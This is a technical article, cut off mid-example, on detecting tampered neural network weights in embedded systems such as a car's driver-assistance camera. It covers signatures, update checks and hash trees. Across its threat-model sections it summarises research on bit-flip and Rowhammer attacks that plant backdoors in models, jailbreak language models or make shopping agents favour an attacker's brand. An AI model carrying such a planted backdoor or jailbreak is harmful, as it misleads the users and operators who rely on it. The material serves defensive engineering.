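# Detecting unauthorised changes to neural network weights on embedded systems and alarming redundant copies in virtual machines

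## How weights are stored and what a weight alarm has to do

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the position of a pedestrian, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers fix the order of these operations, but the numbers to multiply by come from training, in which a computer adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers call these numbers weights (also parameters or coefficients). Loading different weights into the same code in effect produces a different program.

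Many neural networks run on embedded systems, which are computers built into products such as cars or medical implants. Their weights are stored as ordinary data in memory, so anyone who can write to that memory can alter how the product behaves without changing its code. A hardware fault can have the same effect. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI/ML Workloads Need Extra Security*, Gajinder Panesar of the chip-design firm Siemens EDA warns that weights which are "stale, corrupted, or tampered with" can give wrong results. A weight alarm detects such a change, determines whether it was authorised, and warns whatever depends on the model, including any spare copies.

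A driver-assistance camera behind a car's windscreen, for example, uses a neural network to mark vehicles and pedestrians in each frame. Other software uses the marks to warn the driver or apply the brakes. In this example, the car carries two copies of the network, a main model and a backup.

### Weights as stored numbers

The basic step inside the network is a weighted sum. One unit takes some inputs, multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results:

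y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The unit usually also adds a bias, which is another trained number. With inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 5, −2 and 1, and no bias, the sum is 10 − 2 + 3 = 11. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero and pass positive ones on unchanged, so this unit would pass on 11.

Memory holds only bits (0s and 1s), so the device needs a rule for reading them as weights. Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. A 32-bit float has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits m. Its value is (−1)ˢ × 1.m × 2^(e−127).

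Embedded devices more often use 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127 and take a quarter of the space. MobileNetV2, a compact image network, shrinks from 13.6 MB to 3.4 MB when converted to 8-bit integers (Le, Le and Vo, 2026, *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*). *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 8-bit integers as the common format for comparing small AI chips because every accelerator in the test supported them.

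Engineers call the conversion quantisation. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that a stored integer z represents the real value s(z − z₀), where s is a scale and z₀ is an offset that many schemes set to zero. With a scale of 0.01 and no offset, a stored 5 means 0.05. A whole array of weights can share one scale. Common software keeps the biases at 32 bits because they take up little room and rounding them would shift every output they feed.

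Quantised weights are stored in two's complement form, which allows for negative integers, as *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes. The highest of the eight bits counts as −128, and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

### What one flipped bit does

A bit flip changes one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The 8-bit integer 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the highest bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. In the weighted sum above, this change drops the unit's total from 11 to −245, so the unit passes on 0.

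A bit flip can change a floating-point weight by much more. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the stored exponent to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as the 32-bit float, so the arithmetic is the same.

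| Stored weight | Bit that flips | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer 5 | lowest | 4 |
| 8-bit integer 5 | highest | −123 |
| 32-bit float 0.5 | highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 32-bit float 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| 32-bit float 0.5 | highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit float 4.0 | highest exponent bit | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The last row shows that the direction of a flip matters. When a 1 in the exponent turns into a 0, the weight shrinks towards zero, and the error can't exceed the weight's original size. But every float smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and trained weights are mostly small, so a flip in that bit is nearly always from 0 to 1, the more harmful direction.

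Storing weights as integers limits the damage from a single bit flip, which can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. The size of the error still depends heavily on which bit flips. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error when every bit flips independently with a small probability. For an 8-bit weight, the squared place values of the bits add up to 21,845, and the top bit contributes 16,384, or three quarters of the total.

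The effect of a bit flip on the network depends on where it lands. Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in ResNet18, an image classifier that starts at about 96 per cent accuracy. The median drop in accuracy was 0 percentage points for flips in the 8-bit weights and 75 points for flips in the small arrays that stay at high precision. Across the six image and speech networks in the study, the 8-bit arrays hold up to 99.8 per cent of the parameter bits, so a random fault will usually do little harm, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip.

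An alarm therefore has to cover the biases and scales as well as the weights themselves. A checker that read only the large 8-bit arrays could cover 99.8 per cent of the bits and still miss the ones that do the most harm when changed. Changing one scale alters every weight that depends on it but leaves the stored integers unchanged.

Language models are also vulnerable to bit flips. Ko and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, at an average of 0.15 flips per trial. The model collapsed in one trial in 100, so a single flip can be enough. But the experiment flipped bits in the intermediate results of the computation as well as in the weights, and there were about 156 billion intermediate values compared with one billion weights. Most of the flips would therefore have been in values that a weight alarm doesn't check.

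Bits can flip without an attacker. Bacellar and colleagues list radiation, temperature swings and aggressive lowering of the supply voltage among the causes in embedded devices. Servers can use strong error-correcting codes, which store extra bits to detect and repair a limited number of flips, but small accelerators often lack the energy and chip area for them.

### From flash to accelerator

The device stores its weights in flash, which keeps its contents without power. When the model loads, software copies the weights into working memory, which is faster but loses its contents when the power stops. From there they go to the accelerator, or neural processing unit. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) describes this unit as a block of multiply-and-add circuits with small, fast memories beside them.

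How weights are stored and loaded varies a good deal by chip. Analog Devices' MAX78000, one of the chips that Millar and colleagues measured, has 512 KB of flash, and its accelerator has a separate 442 KB of memory for weights and 2 KB for biases. With one of its two processor cores in charge, the chip spent 44.89 milliseconds moving weights and data for an image network and 2.96 milliseconds computing. Because loading is so slow on this chip, it makes sense to load a model once and leave it in place. A bit flip after loading can then persist until the next restart.

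The same weight can thus exist in two or three places at once, and changing one copy does not change the others. A start-up check of the flash file therefore cannot detect a later change to the accelerator's copy. Semiconductor Engineering distinguishes between data at rest, in motion and in use, which correspond roughly to the flash file, the transfer and the copy the accelerator is working from. Some chips have no separate load into working memory to check. *A 28 nm AI microcontroller with tightly coupled zero-standby power weight memory* (2025) describes one in which the flash sits directly beside the computing circuits and delivers 256 four-bit weights in one read.

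Small devices can do less to protect their weights. Microcontrollers, the smallest class in the survey by Le and colleagues, run with little or no operating system. A typical one, the STM32F746, has 1 MB of flash and 320 KB of working memory, too little to hold one 3.4 MB copy of MobileNetV2. Running two copies in separate virtual machines requires something like the survey's mid-range boards, which use 5 to 25 watts and run a full operating system, usually Linux. The driver-assistance camera belongs in that class.

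### The security terms

A checker could keep a complete second copy of the weights and compare the two byte by byte, but a digest takes less space. A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a hash function computes from data of any size, and it changes if the data change. SHA-256, a standard hash function, always produces a 32-byte digest. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, but their SHA-256 digests begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. A reference value is a digest that serves as the trusted record of the correct weights.

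But anyone can compute a digest, so an intruder who can overwrite both the camera's weights and its stored reference value can write a matching pair that passes the check. A message authentication code also depends on a secret key, so the same intruder would need the key or have to guess the code. A guess at a 128-bit code has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being correct.

The key has to be present wherever the check happens. If a manufacturer sends one weight file to a million cars that share a key, anyone who extracts it from one car can compromise the rest. A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The manufacturer signs the file with a private key that never leaves its premises, and each car checks the signature with a public key. Someone who extracts the public key still can't sign files. A valid signature shows where the weights came from and that nobody has altered them since,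 but not that they are the newest, because last year's file also has a valid signature.

A security processor protects the keys and the checks. It is a processor, or an isolated mode of one, that is separate from whatever runs the model. In the camera, the main processor can submit a weight file and receive a pass or a fail, but cannot read the key. Semiconductor Engineering uses two related terms. A hardware root of trust performs operations such as authentication without exposing its keys, and a trusted execution environment is a protected area that admits only highly trusted software. The article also reports that many accelerator designs, particularly from start-ups, had no root of trust, so the rest of the system has to supply one.

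A virtual machine is a computer defined in software. Several can share one physical machine, each with its own operating system and its own apparent memory. The camera's main model runs in one and its backup in another, so a crash in the first doesn't necessarily stop the second. The hypervisor is the software layer that creates virtual machines, keeps them apart and passes signals between them. If programs in both machines write to address 1000, the hypervisor's mapping sends the two writes to different places in physical memory. Those places may still be on the same memory chip, where an attacker can sometimes flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, a technique called Rowhammer.

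### The whole sequence

Suppose one weight in the main model changes from 5 to −123 while the car is moving. A complete weight alarm would work as follows, from the factory to the repair.

1. Record the correct weights. Before the car leaves the factory, the manufacturer computes digests of the weights, biases and scales and signs them. The security processor holds these as its reference values.
2. Watch. As the car drives, the security processor keeps reading blocks of weights from both virtual machines and computing their digests afresh.
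3. Detect a change. The digest of the block with the −123 no longer matches its reference value.
4. Decide whether it was authorised. The security processor looks for a signed update that would account for the new digest and finds none.
5. Alarm the copies. The hypervisor carries the signal to the virtual machine that runs the backup, and the braking software stops using the main model's output.
6. Move to a safe state. If the backup's own weights pass a check, it takes over. Otherwise the car switches the assistance function off and alerts the driver.
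7. Restore. The security processor reloads the main model from a golden copy, a protected set of known-good weights, and checks the result before the main model returns to service.

This arrangement combines parts that engineers have documented separately. The closest published match for the whole arrangement is a patent family that includes Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries' *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, though patents describe designs and don't show that a working product exists.

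The comparison in step 3 can't tell a legitimate update from an attack, because both change the digest. Step 4 is needed to tell them apart. It requires a record of who may change the weights, and that record has to change together with the weights, or every update will set off the alarm.

Detection latency, the time between the alteration and the alarm, also matters because the camera keeps using the bad weight throughout it. If the checker needs one second to check all the weights and the camera takes 30 frames a second, a flip just behind the checker's current position can affect about 30 frames before the checker reaches it. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in that time.

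The backup needs its own check before it takes over, because it is only useful if it doesn't have the same fault. A random bit flip in one machine's memory probably won't have affected the other machine's copy. But if a properly signed update delivered bad weights, both copies will have them and every digest will match, so comparing digests won't reveal the fault.

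## Deciding which alterations the system must catch

Weights can change in several ways, and no single check catches them all. In the driver-assistance camera, a thief could swap the weight file in flash, malware could overwrite the loaded weights in working memory, and radiation could flip a bit in either place. Engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which lists the attackers and accidents the system must handle and what each can do.

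The threat model for a weight alarm needs to cover who can use each route for changing the weights, which copy it alters, whether the change survives a restart, and what kind of check could reveal it.

### Replaced files and forged updates

The most direct way to alter the weights is to replace the model file in flash. A service technician, a thief with the circuit board on a bench, or malware with permission to write files could do it. The change survives every restart because the camera loads its weights from that file. Replacing the file also gives the attacker the most freedom, since it can change every weight at once.

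A digest or signature check at start-up easily catches a replaced file, because it reads the copy that changed. But if the checker reads the file from flash and the loader then reads it again, the file could change between the two reads. Checking the copy in working memory after loading avoids this problem.

An attacker can change the same file without touching the car by sending a forged update through the manufacturer's own channel, and one forgery can reach a whole fleet. A signature check stops a forger who lacks the manufacturer's private key, but not someone who has stolen the key, an insider who can get a bad file signed, or someone who resends an older signed file.

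Every digest can match, in both the main model and the backup, if the installed file is an old version or a bad file with a valid new signature. A version check can reject the old file. Detecting the bad file requires testing how the model behaves, for example on a fixed set of images with known answers.

### Writes by compromised software

Malware that controls the camera's operating system or the program that runs the model can write directly to the loaded weights. By then the start-up check has passed, so only a check that repeats while the car is moving can detect the change. A restart reloads good weights from flash, but the malware may still be on the device and alter them again.

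Error-correcting memory doesn't detect changes made by this route. The hardware computes new check bits for whatever software writes, so deliberately altered weights pass the same checks as the originals.

If the checker always reads the weights in the same order, an attacker who knows that order could also write malware that restores the original values just before each reading and puts the altered ones back afterwards. An attacker who relies on memory faults has much less control, since a weak memory cell usually flips in only one direction.

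### Memory faults that an attacker induces

Using Rowhammer, a program with ordinary user rights can alter weights it has no permission to write to, by flipping bits that belong to another program or virtual machine on the same memory chip. Rowhammer works on DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and larger embedded boards, which stores each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away.

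These flips leave the flash file intact, so a start-up check passes and a full restart restores the correct weights. Restarting only the model's program may not be enough, because Linux keeps recently read parts of files in memory for reuse. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, flipped bits in this cached memory, so a restarted program could read the same altered data.

The earliest attacks on weights aimed to ruin a model's accuracy. Rakin and colleagues' bit-flip attack of 2019 used the exact weights and some test data to find the few bits that would do the most damage if flipped. DeepHammer (2020) produced such flips in the physical memory of an ordinary processor. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) used physical flips to plant a backdoor, which changes the model's answer only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

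By 2025 a single bit flip could be enough for either purpose. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU), with error correction switched off. They produced only eight flips across the four memory banks they tested, but one flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers, including ResNet50 and VGG16, by 56 to 80 per cent.

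*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor in a full-precision model by flipping one bit. The altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer on 99.6 per cent of triggered inputs on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.06 per cent. That is about six extra mistakes in 10,000 images, too few for a driver to notice or a routine accuracy test to detect. The test data included traffic signs, so the result is relevant to a car's camera.

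OneFlip works on full-precision weights, but embedded devices more often use 8-bit integers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SOLEFLIP, an attack that can also insert a backdoor into quantised models by flipping one bit. A runtime check therefore has to cover every bit. A checker that read a random 1 per cent of the weights on each pass would have a 1 in 100 chance per pass of reading the changed weight, and about a 63 per cent chance of having read it after 100 passes.

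### Attackers who do not know the weights

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the weights. Abumandour and colleagues tested whether keeping the weights secret, or changing them often, would protect the model. Their attack, CoarseHammer, requires the network's architecture but none of its parameter values. It targets the small high-precision arrays, such as biases, and can use a flip in any of their bits.

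They tested the attack on six image and speech networks and four language models, under three conditions:

- With simulated flips that always landed in the intended arrays, between 81.5 and 100 per cent of runs reduced the model to random guessing. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips.
- With simulated memory in which only one bit in 100 million could flip, up to 84 per cent of runs succeeded. The 2019 bit-flip attack, DeepHammer and a third earlier attack never did.
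- With physical flips on a real server, the median accuracy of every model fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. ResNet50 went from 96.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent.

The server had the standard Rowhammer protection that manufacturers build into most modern memory chips. Some of the attacked networks were as small as the models on embedded devices, including a speech-command network with 22,600 parameters.

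Continual retraining didn't protect the models either. In a test with up to four flips per round over 50 rounds of retraining, four of the six networks always ended at the accuracy of random guessing. ResNet18 and ResNet50, which had started above 94 per cent, fell to averages of 16.4 and 24.6 per cent. Limiting the range of intermediate values, a common defence, left the attack's success rate unchanged. Aegis, a defence that answers each input from a randomly chosen point in the network, raised the median number of flips needed to defeat ResNet18 only from four to six.

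Keeping the weights secret does little to stop an attacker who only wants the model to fail. An attacker who wants to insert a precise backdoor needs to know the weights, but often knows them already because many products use publicly available models.

### Language models and agents

Attacks on language models can leave the output fluent and plausible. *PrisonBreak* (2024) shows that at most 25 bit flips can jailbreak a language model, so that it answers harmful requests it was trained to refuse. When the search considered only bits that could flip on the actual memory chip, two vulnerable locations were enough.

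In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used fewer than 50 bit flips to make models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families give chosen false answers to chosen questions. One altered model named William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answered unrelated questions correctly. They also cite an earlier attack that crippled Qwen3-14B with one flip.

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web shops, and an attacker can target their intermediate steps as well as their final answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, altered six 8-bit models that acted as shopping agents. When the user's request contained a trigger word such as "sneakers", the agents recommended the attacker's chosen brand in 92.6 to 99.2 per cent of cases. A second version of the attack made the agent use a different shopping platform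 but left the final recommendation unchanged, so comparing only the final answers would not reveal it.

That study assumes an attacker who knows every parameter and can flip any chosen bit. Its percentages measure the effect the flips would have and give little information about how often an attacker could produce them.

Bit flips can also make a model use more computation by lengthening its output. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a small part called the router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Some of these sub-networks largely control when the model stops writing. To find out how large the effect could be, the researchers switched these off by hand, and disabling fewer than four on average made the output about 60 times longer. They then used bit flips in the router's weights to lengthen the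 output of four models.

A digest check can detect all these attacks in the same way, because whether a flip causes gibberish, a false answer or an unwanted purchase, it changes a stored weight and therefore the digest. Someone who monitors the model's output has to know what to look for, and the subtler attacks produce very few visible signs.

### Simulated flips and real ones

An experimenter simulating an attack in software can change any bit, but a real memory chip has a limited set of weak cells in fixed places. *ROBBIN* (2026) criticises earlier backdoor research for assuming that an attacker can flip any bit, and notes that weak cells differ so much between chips that a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another. In 2021, Tol and colleagues made a similar complaint about simulated backdoors.

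The rarest-flip condition in the CoarseHammer tests had one weak cell per 100 million bits. At that rate, a 3.4 MB model such as the 8-bit MobileNetV2, which has about 27 million bits, would cover 0.27 weak cells on average if it were placed in memory at random, so an attack that needs one exact bit would almost always fail. In physical attacks, the attacker overcomes this by influencing where the system places the victim's data, which requires knowing the particular chip and spending time on the particular machine.

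Simulations indicate how much damage a bit flip could do, and physical experiments show which attackers could cause one. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on language models by whether the flips were simulated or physical. It counts PrisonBreak and TFL among the attacks that physically flipped bits in weights, PrisonBreak in GPU memory and TFL in a processor's main memory.

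Anyone designing an alarm for a product that will be on the road for ten years should probably assume that the gap between the two will shrink, as it did on GPUs within about a year.

### Data-centre GPUs and embedded memory

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the RTX A6000 with error correction turned off. GPUHammer produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte in 2025. In 2026, GPUBreach produced 45, GDDRHammer 758 and GPUThor about 114,000.

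The attackers' aims also changed. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GPUThor all altered page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program could use this to read and write any other program's GPU memory. The attacker can then rewrite any number of weights without flipping another bit, so a defence designed to catch only a few changed bits is no longer enough.

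NVIDIA had recommended error correction against these attacks, and it stopped the earlier ones but not GPUThor. The error-correcting code on these cards can repair one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. Programs could still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the crash. In one case, three flips fell close enough together to go unreported. The researchers used such errors to take full control of the host computer.

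The same researchers found no flips on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with two other types of memory. But the flips they did find mean that an alarm shouldn't treat error correction as proof that the weights are intact.

There is less evidence from embedded hardware. All the physical attacks on weights described so far ran on servers, desktop computers or workstation cards. The closest to an embedded board is BridgeHammer, which Wang and colleagues ran on a desktop Intel chip whose processor and GPU share one memory, as they do on many embedded boards. Because the memory is shared, a program on the processor could alter weights that the GPU then used. A separate graphics card keeps its own copy of the weights, which bit flips in main memory don't affect.

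BridgeHammer planted backdoors in three image networks, each in 8-bit and 32-bit form. On average, 88.9 per cent of triggered images produced the attacker's answer, and the models still classified 86.3 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The bit flips happened after the system had loaded the weights and before it processed the first image, so a checker that examined only the weight file would have missed them.

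Evidence also suggests that embedded memory is vulnerable. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite tests in which causing a bit flip took 139,000 accesses in DDR3, an older type of memory, 10,000 in its successor DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones and embedded boards. NVIDIA's advice on GPUHammer named Jetson, its line of embedded boards, among the products on which to enable error correction, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Its guidance on GPUThor covers both graphics cards and systems-on-chips, which combine a processor and GPU, according to OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium.

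The camera's main protection against Rowhammer is that the attacker has to run a program on it, and a camera, unlike a cloud server, isn't designed to run strangers' programs. The realistic danger is an attacker who has already compromised something less important on the same board, such as a media player in its own virtual machine, and uses Rowhammer to get past the hypervisor's separation. If nothing on the board accepts outside code, this attack is a much lower priority.

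Rowhammer also doesn't affect every type of memory. Small accelerators such as the MAX78000 hold their weights in on-chip SRAM, which stores bits in transistor circuits rather than as charge that leaks away. Software writes, physical fault injection and radiation can still alter those weights.

### Physical fault injection and accidents

Someone with the device in hand can disturb the chip itself. BlockJack, by Wang, Boy and colleagues, lists the main methods. Clock and voltage glitching disrupt the chip's timing or power supply during a chosen operation, electromagnetic pulses induce brief currents in a small area, and focused light, usually from a laser, disturbs selected circuit elements. An attacker would normally need to remove the camera from the car, so these attacks matter most for products that thieves or dishonest owners can take apart.

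The effect of a disturbance depends on what the chip is doing when it happens. A disturbance during loading can leave wrong weights in working memory until the next restart, and one during an update can leave them in flash. A digest will reveal either change. If the disturbance hits the arithmetic, the output is wrong but every stored weight is still correct, so only a comparison with a second copy's output could reveal the fault. The attacker may also target the check itself, so that a failed comparison counts as a pass.

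Accidental bit flips, for example from radiation, can occur in any copy. Flash cells lose charge as they age, and the resulting errors survive a restart. An error in working memory usually disappears when the device reloads the weights, but a permanently damaged cell will produce the same error in the same place.

A digest can't distinguish an accident from an attack, but the location of the change can help. In some 8-bit networks, only about 0.2 per cent of the parameter bits lie in the small high-precision arrays that an attacker would prefer. Two independent accidental flips would both land in those arrays about four times in a million. The system should therefore treat two changes there as hostile, which requires separate digests for the small arrays.

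Lin, Qu and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the count of corrected memory errors could also reveal Rowhammer. On the NVIDIA cards they tested, however, the counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped, so a flat count is weak evidence that no attack is happening.

### What a weight check cannot see

A model's output also depends on data and code other than its weights. Faults in these can change that output while every weight digest still matches.

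Language models store intermediate results for the text they have already read in a key-value cache, so that they don't have to compute them again. When many users' requests begin with the same instructions, the server can keep one copy of these results and share it between them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes 2,400 software trials that flipped single bits in such shared data. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in each number, the model almost never broke down and its altered answers stayed coherent. One answer named oxygen where the original had named helium.

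The damage affected only requests that used the altered data, and it did not fade over time. This cache can't have a factory reference value, because the server creates the contents as it runs. But the shared parts don't change once the server has computed them, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recorded a checksum of these parts, a short value for detecting errors, and checked it before each batch of requests. This caught any single flip with very little slowdown. They simulated the flips, and nobody had yet shown that Rowhammer could reach a chosen block of this cache.

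Address tables are another weak point, because they determine which data the model reads. BlockJack altered the table that links each user's request to its part of the key-value cache, so the model read another user's data. In 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2 and 41.1 per cent of the altered responses, depending on the model, recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the patient's question. The researchers also demonstrated the attack with physical bit flips. The developers of two affected serving programs proposed patches that check the table entries but slow the programs somewhat.

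*Deep TROJ* (2024) describes a bit flip in a page table that makes the model read one block of weights in place of another. Neither block has changed, so if the security processor reads physical memory directly, it will find the correct weights in the correct place and raise no alarm. To detect the change, it has to read the weights through the same page tables as the model, or check the tables too.

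Attackers can also alter the code that runs the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped one bit in this code and found that all known defences missed it, generally because they protected only the model. GPUBreach changed one decision point in NVIDIA's standard mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models using the library from as much as 80 per cent to zero.

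Some systems compile part of their code while they run, to make it faster. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the software that manages this compiled code for language models. By physically flipping one bit in a processor's memory, they could make any of four models produce gibberish. A different flip left the output correct but made the model 97 to 125 times slower. The attack needed no knowledge of the model and got past two recent defences for language models.

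A slowdown of that kind would be serious in a car. If the camera normally takes a thirtieth of a second per frame, a hundredfold slowdown would increase that to more than three seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels over 90 metres. Because the weights and the answers would still be correct, only a time limit on each result would reveal the fault.

The threat model for an image network in a camera can omit the key-value cache, because the network has none, but it must still include the code and address tables. The mathematics library and other fixed code can have signed digests, as the weights do. Code that the device compiles as it runs is harder to check, because its digest can't be computed until the device has compiled it. For a camera, the simplest solution is to compile all the code at the factory.

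### The routes side by side

In the table, a restart means that the whole device loses power and reads its weights from flash again.

| Route | Who can do it | Copy of the weights it alters | Survives a restart? | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model file | Anyone who can write to the flash, such as a technician, a thief or malware | Flash, then every copy loaded from it | Yes | Digest or signature check at start-up, on the loaded copy |
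| Forged update | Someone with access to the update channel and a stolen key, a dishonest signer or an old signed file | Flash, often for both the main model and the backup | Yes | Signature and version checks, or a test on known inputs if the signature is valid |
| Write by compromised software | Malware that can write to the model's memory | Working memory or accelerator memory | No, but surviving malware can repeat it | Repeated digests by a checker that the malware can't reach |
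| Induced memory fault | A program that shares the DRAM chip, without permission to write to the weights | Working memory | No | Repeated digests that cover every bit |
| Physical fault injection | Someone with the device in hand | Whichever copy is in use, or none if only the arithmetic is disturbed | Only if it affects flash | Digests for changed weights, comparison of outputs for disturbed arithmetic |
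| Radiation or ageing | Nobody | Any copy | Yes in flash or a damaged cell, otherwise no | Repeated digests, with error correction for small errors |
| Fault in cached data, code or address tables | Mostly the same attackers as for induced memory faults | None | Usually no | Checksums on cached data, digests of code, checks on table entries, time limits |

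## Storing and updating weights so that only authorised changes get in

To tell a genuine update from an attack, the camera needs a definition of an authorised change that a machine can test. New weights count as authorised if they pass three checks:

- They arrive with a valid digital signature from a key on the camera's list of permitted keys.
- The signed data name this type of camera, or this individual camera.
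- Their version number is no lower than the last one the camera accepted.

Every other change counts as unauthorised, whether malware, a thief or radiation caused it, so the system doesn't need to determine anyone's intentions. A harmful file still passes all three checks if an insider gets it signed.

### What the manufacturer signs

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends putting a single signature on a manifest, which lists each of the model's files with its digest. If each file had its own signature instead, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases.

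The list has to include biases and the label file as well as the weights. Flores, Lin and Reyes, of the security company Trend Micro, changed one bias in an image classifier, which then labelled every animal "goldfish". They also produced false answers without changing the model, by editing the text file that converts its numbered outputs into words. In the camera, swapping two labels could cause pedestrians to be reported as lamp posts while every weight digest still matched.

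CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. But the device usually runs a different file from the one training produced. Converting the weights to 8-bit integers creates a new file, which the original signature doesn't cover.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured this gap for language models that people download to their own computers. Most users run a compressed version in the GGUF format, often made by a third party. None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories they examined recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and expect an identical file. In a trial on four repositories, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, seven of the eight files they tried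 came out identical on an ordinary PC processor.

A dishonest converter can validly sign a file with a backdoor, so a signature on the converted file doesn't by itself rule out tampering during conversion. The camera's manufacturer should therefore convert the model itself, or repeat a supplier's conversion and compare the results, before signing the file that the camera will run.

### From the factory to working memory

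An update to the camera could then go through these steps:

1. The manufacturer converts the model, computes the digests, writes the camera type and version number into the manifest and signs it.
2. The camera downloads the files into a spare area of flash while the old model keeps running.
3. The security processor checks the signature, camera type and version number. It then recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the manifest.
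4. If everything matches, the camera selects the new files and restarts the model while the car is parked.
5. At this start-up and every later one, the security processor repeats the checks, lets the loader copy the weights into working memory and computes the digests of the loaded copy.
6. If these match too, it adopts the new digests as its reference values. It raises its stored version number once the new model has run successfully.

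CoSAI also recommends checking twice, once after download and again just before loading. Step 5 goes further by also reading the loaded copy.

Some accelerators need the weights in a different order from the one in the file, so the digest of the rearranged copy won't match the file's. The manufacturer can run the same loader at the factory and sign the digests of the rearranged weights as well.

The main model and the backup should update at different times, so that a failed update doesn't disable both. While one runs version 8 and the other still runs version 7, both are legitimate, so the security processor needs a separate set of reference values for each copy, or a genuine update will set off the alarm.

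### Stopping a return to old versions

An attacker can benefit from installing an old signed file if the manufacturer has since fixed a weakness in it. The version check prevents this only if the attacker can't reset the stored version number. A number in ordinary flash is easy to overwrite, so the camera needs a counter that can only go up. Some chips make this counter from a row of one-time fuses and burn one more each time the number rises. A row of 64 fuses allows 64 increases, enough for occasional factory updates.

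If the camera raises the counter before the new model has run, and that model fails, the camera can't go back to the previous version. The manufacturer can still withdraw a faulty version 8 by signing version 7's weights again as version 9.

The OpenSSF model signing format, the main open standard, doesn't yet include the model version. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the planned additions. Until then, device makers have to define and check their own version field.

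A version check also can't stop someone who has stolen a signing key, because they can choose the version number. They could sign a file with the highest possible version and so block every later genuine update. Requiring signatures from two people who keep their keys in different places makes such an attack harder. The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software, supports both multiple signers and version checks. The camera also needs to be able to remove a stolen key from its permitted list when it receives an instruction signed with a separate key that the manufacturer keeps offline.

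### Finding a changed block with a hash tree

A single digest of a 3.4 MB model can reveal a change but not its location, and the checker has to read the whole model to compute it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the checker verify one part at a time. The manufacturer divides the weights into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until only one digest, called the root, remains. The manufacturer signs the root, and that signature protects every block.

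Here is a tree with four blocks of two weights each. To keep the numbers small, it replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule that adds 3 times the first number to 7 times the second and keeps the remainder after dividing by 100. In block C, the weight 5 changes to −123.

| Part of the tree | Original inputs | Recorded value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 1 and 4 | 31 | 31 |
| Block B | 3 and 0 | 9 | 9 |
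| Block C | 5 and −2 | 1 | 17 |
| Block D | 2 and 6 | 48 | 48 |
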